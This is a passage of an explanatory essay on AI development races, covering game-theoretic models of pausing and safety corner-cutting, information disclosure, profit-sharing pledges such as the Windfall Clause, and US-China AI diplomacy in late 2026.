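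*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers when self-interest could lead countries to accept such a pause. In its model, each country either pauses completely or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A simplified version shows why agreement is difficult. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, and a pause by both countries is worth *P* to each. If two equally matched countries race, each expects ½ × 0.85 = 0.425, so both prefer the pause if *P* is above that. But a country that raced alone would expect 0.85, so each is tempted to cheat unless *P* is above 0.85.

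*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, competing firms want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going, hoping the others will quit.

An early deal to share the prize could make a pause easier to keep. In the simplified example, suppose a binding contract makes any winner give up half of the prize. A country that broke the pause and raced alone would then expect only 0.425, so neither would want to break it if *P* were higher. A pause could also help the countries reach a sharing deal by giving them more time before they learn who will win.

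### What rivals learn about each other's progress

Without a deal, news about who is ahead can also affect how carefully rivals develop the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so being careful slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

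The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams that each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Range of possible capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take the most risks. A reckless team therefore wins only when both are weak, which is uncommon if capabilities vary widely. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The laggard could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2. It would rather have a 20 per cent chance of success than let the leader win, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay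 ahead.

Less hostile teams are safer, and when hostility is lower, public information can become safer than private information. Suppose each team values the other's success half as much as its own, and capability ranges from 0 to 1. The risk is still lowest, at zero, if neither team knows any capability, but it is 56 per cent if each knows only its own and 42 per cent if both know both.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The probability that the first of two states wins is

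e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are their scores and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 0, the outcome is pure chance. If it is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95 per cent.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly settles the race. Public information can show that two states are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut corners. Otherwise, the calming effect is larger. In the example they plot, the ranking changes when *m* is about 6. They also find that disaster risk is never higher when states don't know even their own capability.

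Risk increases if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. A state that is more cautious then lowers its own chance of winning, while some of the benefit goes to its rival. If neither state knows its capability, losing is as bad as disaster, and both states' safety matters equally, each may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's tests were dangerous.

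The paper illustrates the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed this race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, instead led the United States to speed up, because it was public evidence that the country was behind in a close race. These cases make both effects plausible, but the four examples were chosen to illustrate the model and don't test it. The risks of a missile build-up also differ from the risk of an accident during research.

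The effect of openness may change as a technology develops. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a small lead in research gave little advantage, and scientists still published important results. By 1942, the path to a bomb was clearer and the work was secret. If AI follows the same pattern, sharing information about capabilities could be fairly safe early in its development but dangerous near the end.

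Inspections can therefore both help and harm early deals. Most of the enforcement methods rely on them, but inspections also show each side how strong the other is. That does little harm while the deal holds. If it collapses after inspectors have found that the two sides are nearly equal, both will have a strong reason to cut corners.

### A pledge by firms to share their profits

Firms could make early deals too. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. In its example, a firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

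If world output were $100 trillion, a firm with $2 trillion in profits would owe $209 billion. A firm that saw a 1 per cent chance of making that much would expect the promise to cost about $2 billion. In return, it might gain goodwill from the public, its employees and the government. Once it had made the profits, making the same promise would cost the full $209 billion.

Unlike Ruth and Omar's pool, the clause would mostly benefit people who have nothing to offer in return. It insures the firms against losing the race only if they are among the recipients. A court could enforce the contract unless the firm had become powerful enough to ignore the court.

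OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. OpenAI said the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong AI companies. An early promise gives little protection if the firm and its investors can later agree to replace it.

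### The United States and China in late 2026

Forethought assumes even odds, but the real odds are hard to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That suggests an American advantage, but it doesn't show how likely either country is to end up dominant. A seven-month lead could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but it might matter little if progress slowed or the country behind could copy the leader's methods.

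The two governments are also trying to change the odds. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it allows some sales under licence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its restrictions days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that China threatened countermeasures. The United States would have less reason to tighten them if it thought its lead was safe. So there is probably still enough uncertainty for a deal, but the two sides may not agree on the odds. If each is confident of winning, they may find no terms that both will accept.

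Official US-China talks about AI are much narrower than a power-sharing deal. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the dialogue's next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions dividing future resources or limiting what a winner may do.

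On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could improve safety without revealing who is ahead, if they share methods but not results. It could also give them some experience of the technical cooperation needed to verify a larger deal.

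At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Even if both countries honour it, it restricts only how they use AI in war, so the winner of the race would still be free to keep everything.

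So the agreements the two governments announced between September and November 2026 contain no commitment to share power. A larger deal would also face political resistance, since Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Much of the cooperation between the United States and China so far depends on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and a power-sharing deal would have to bind his successors.
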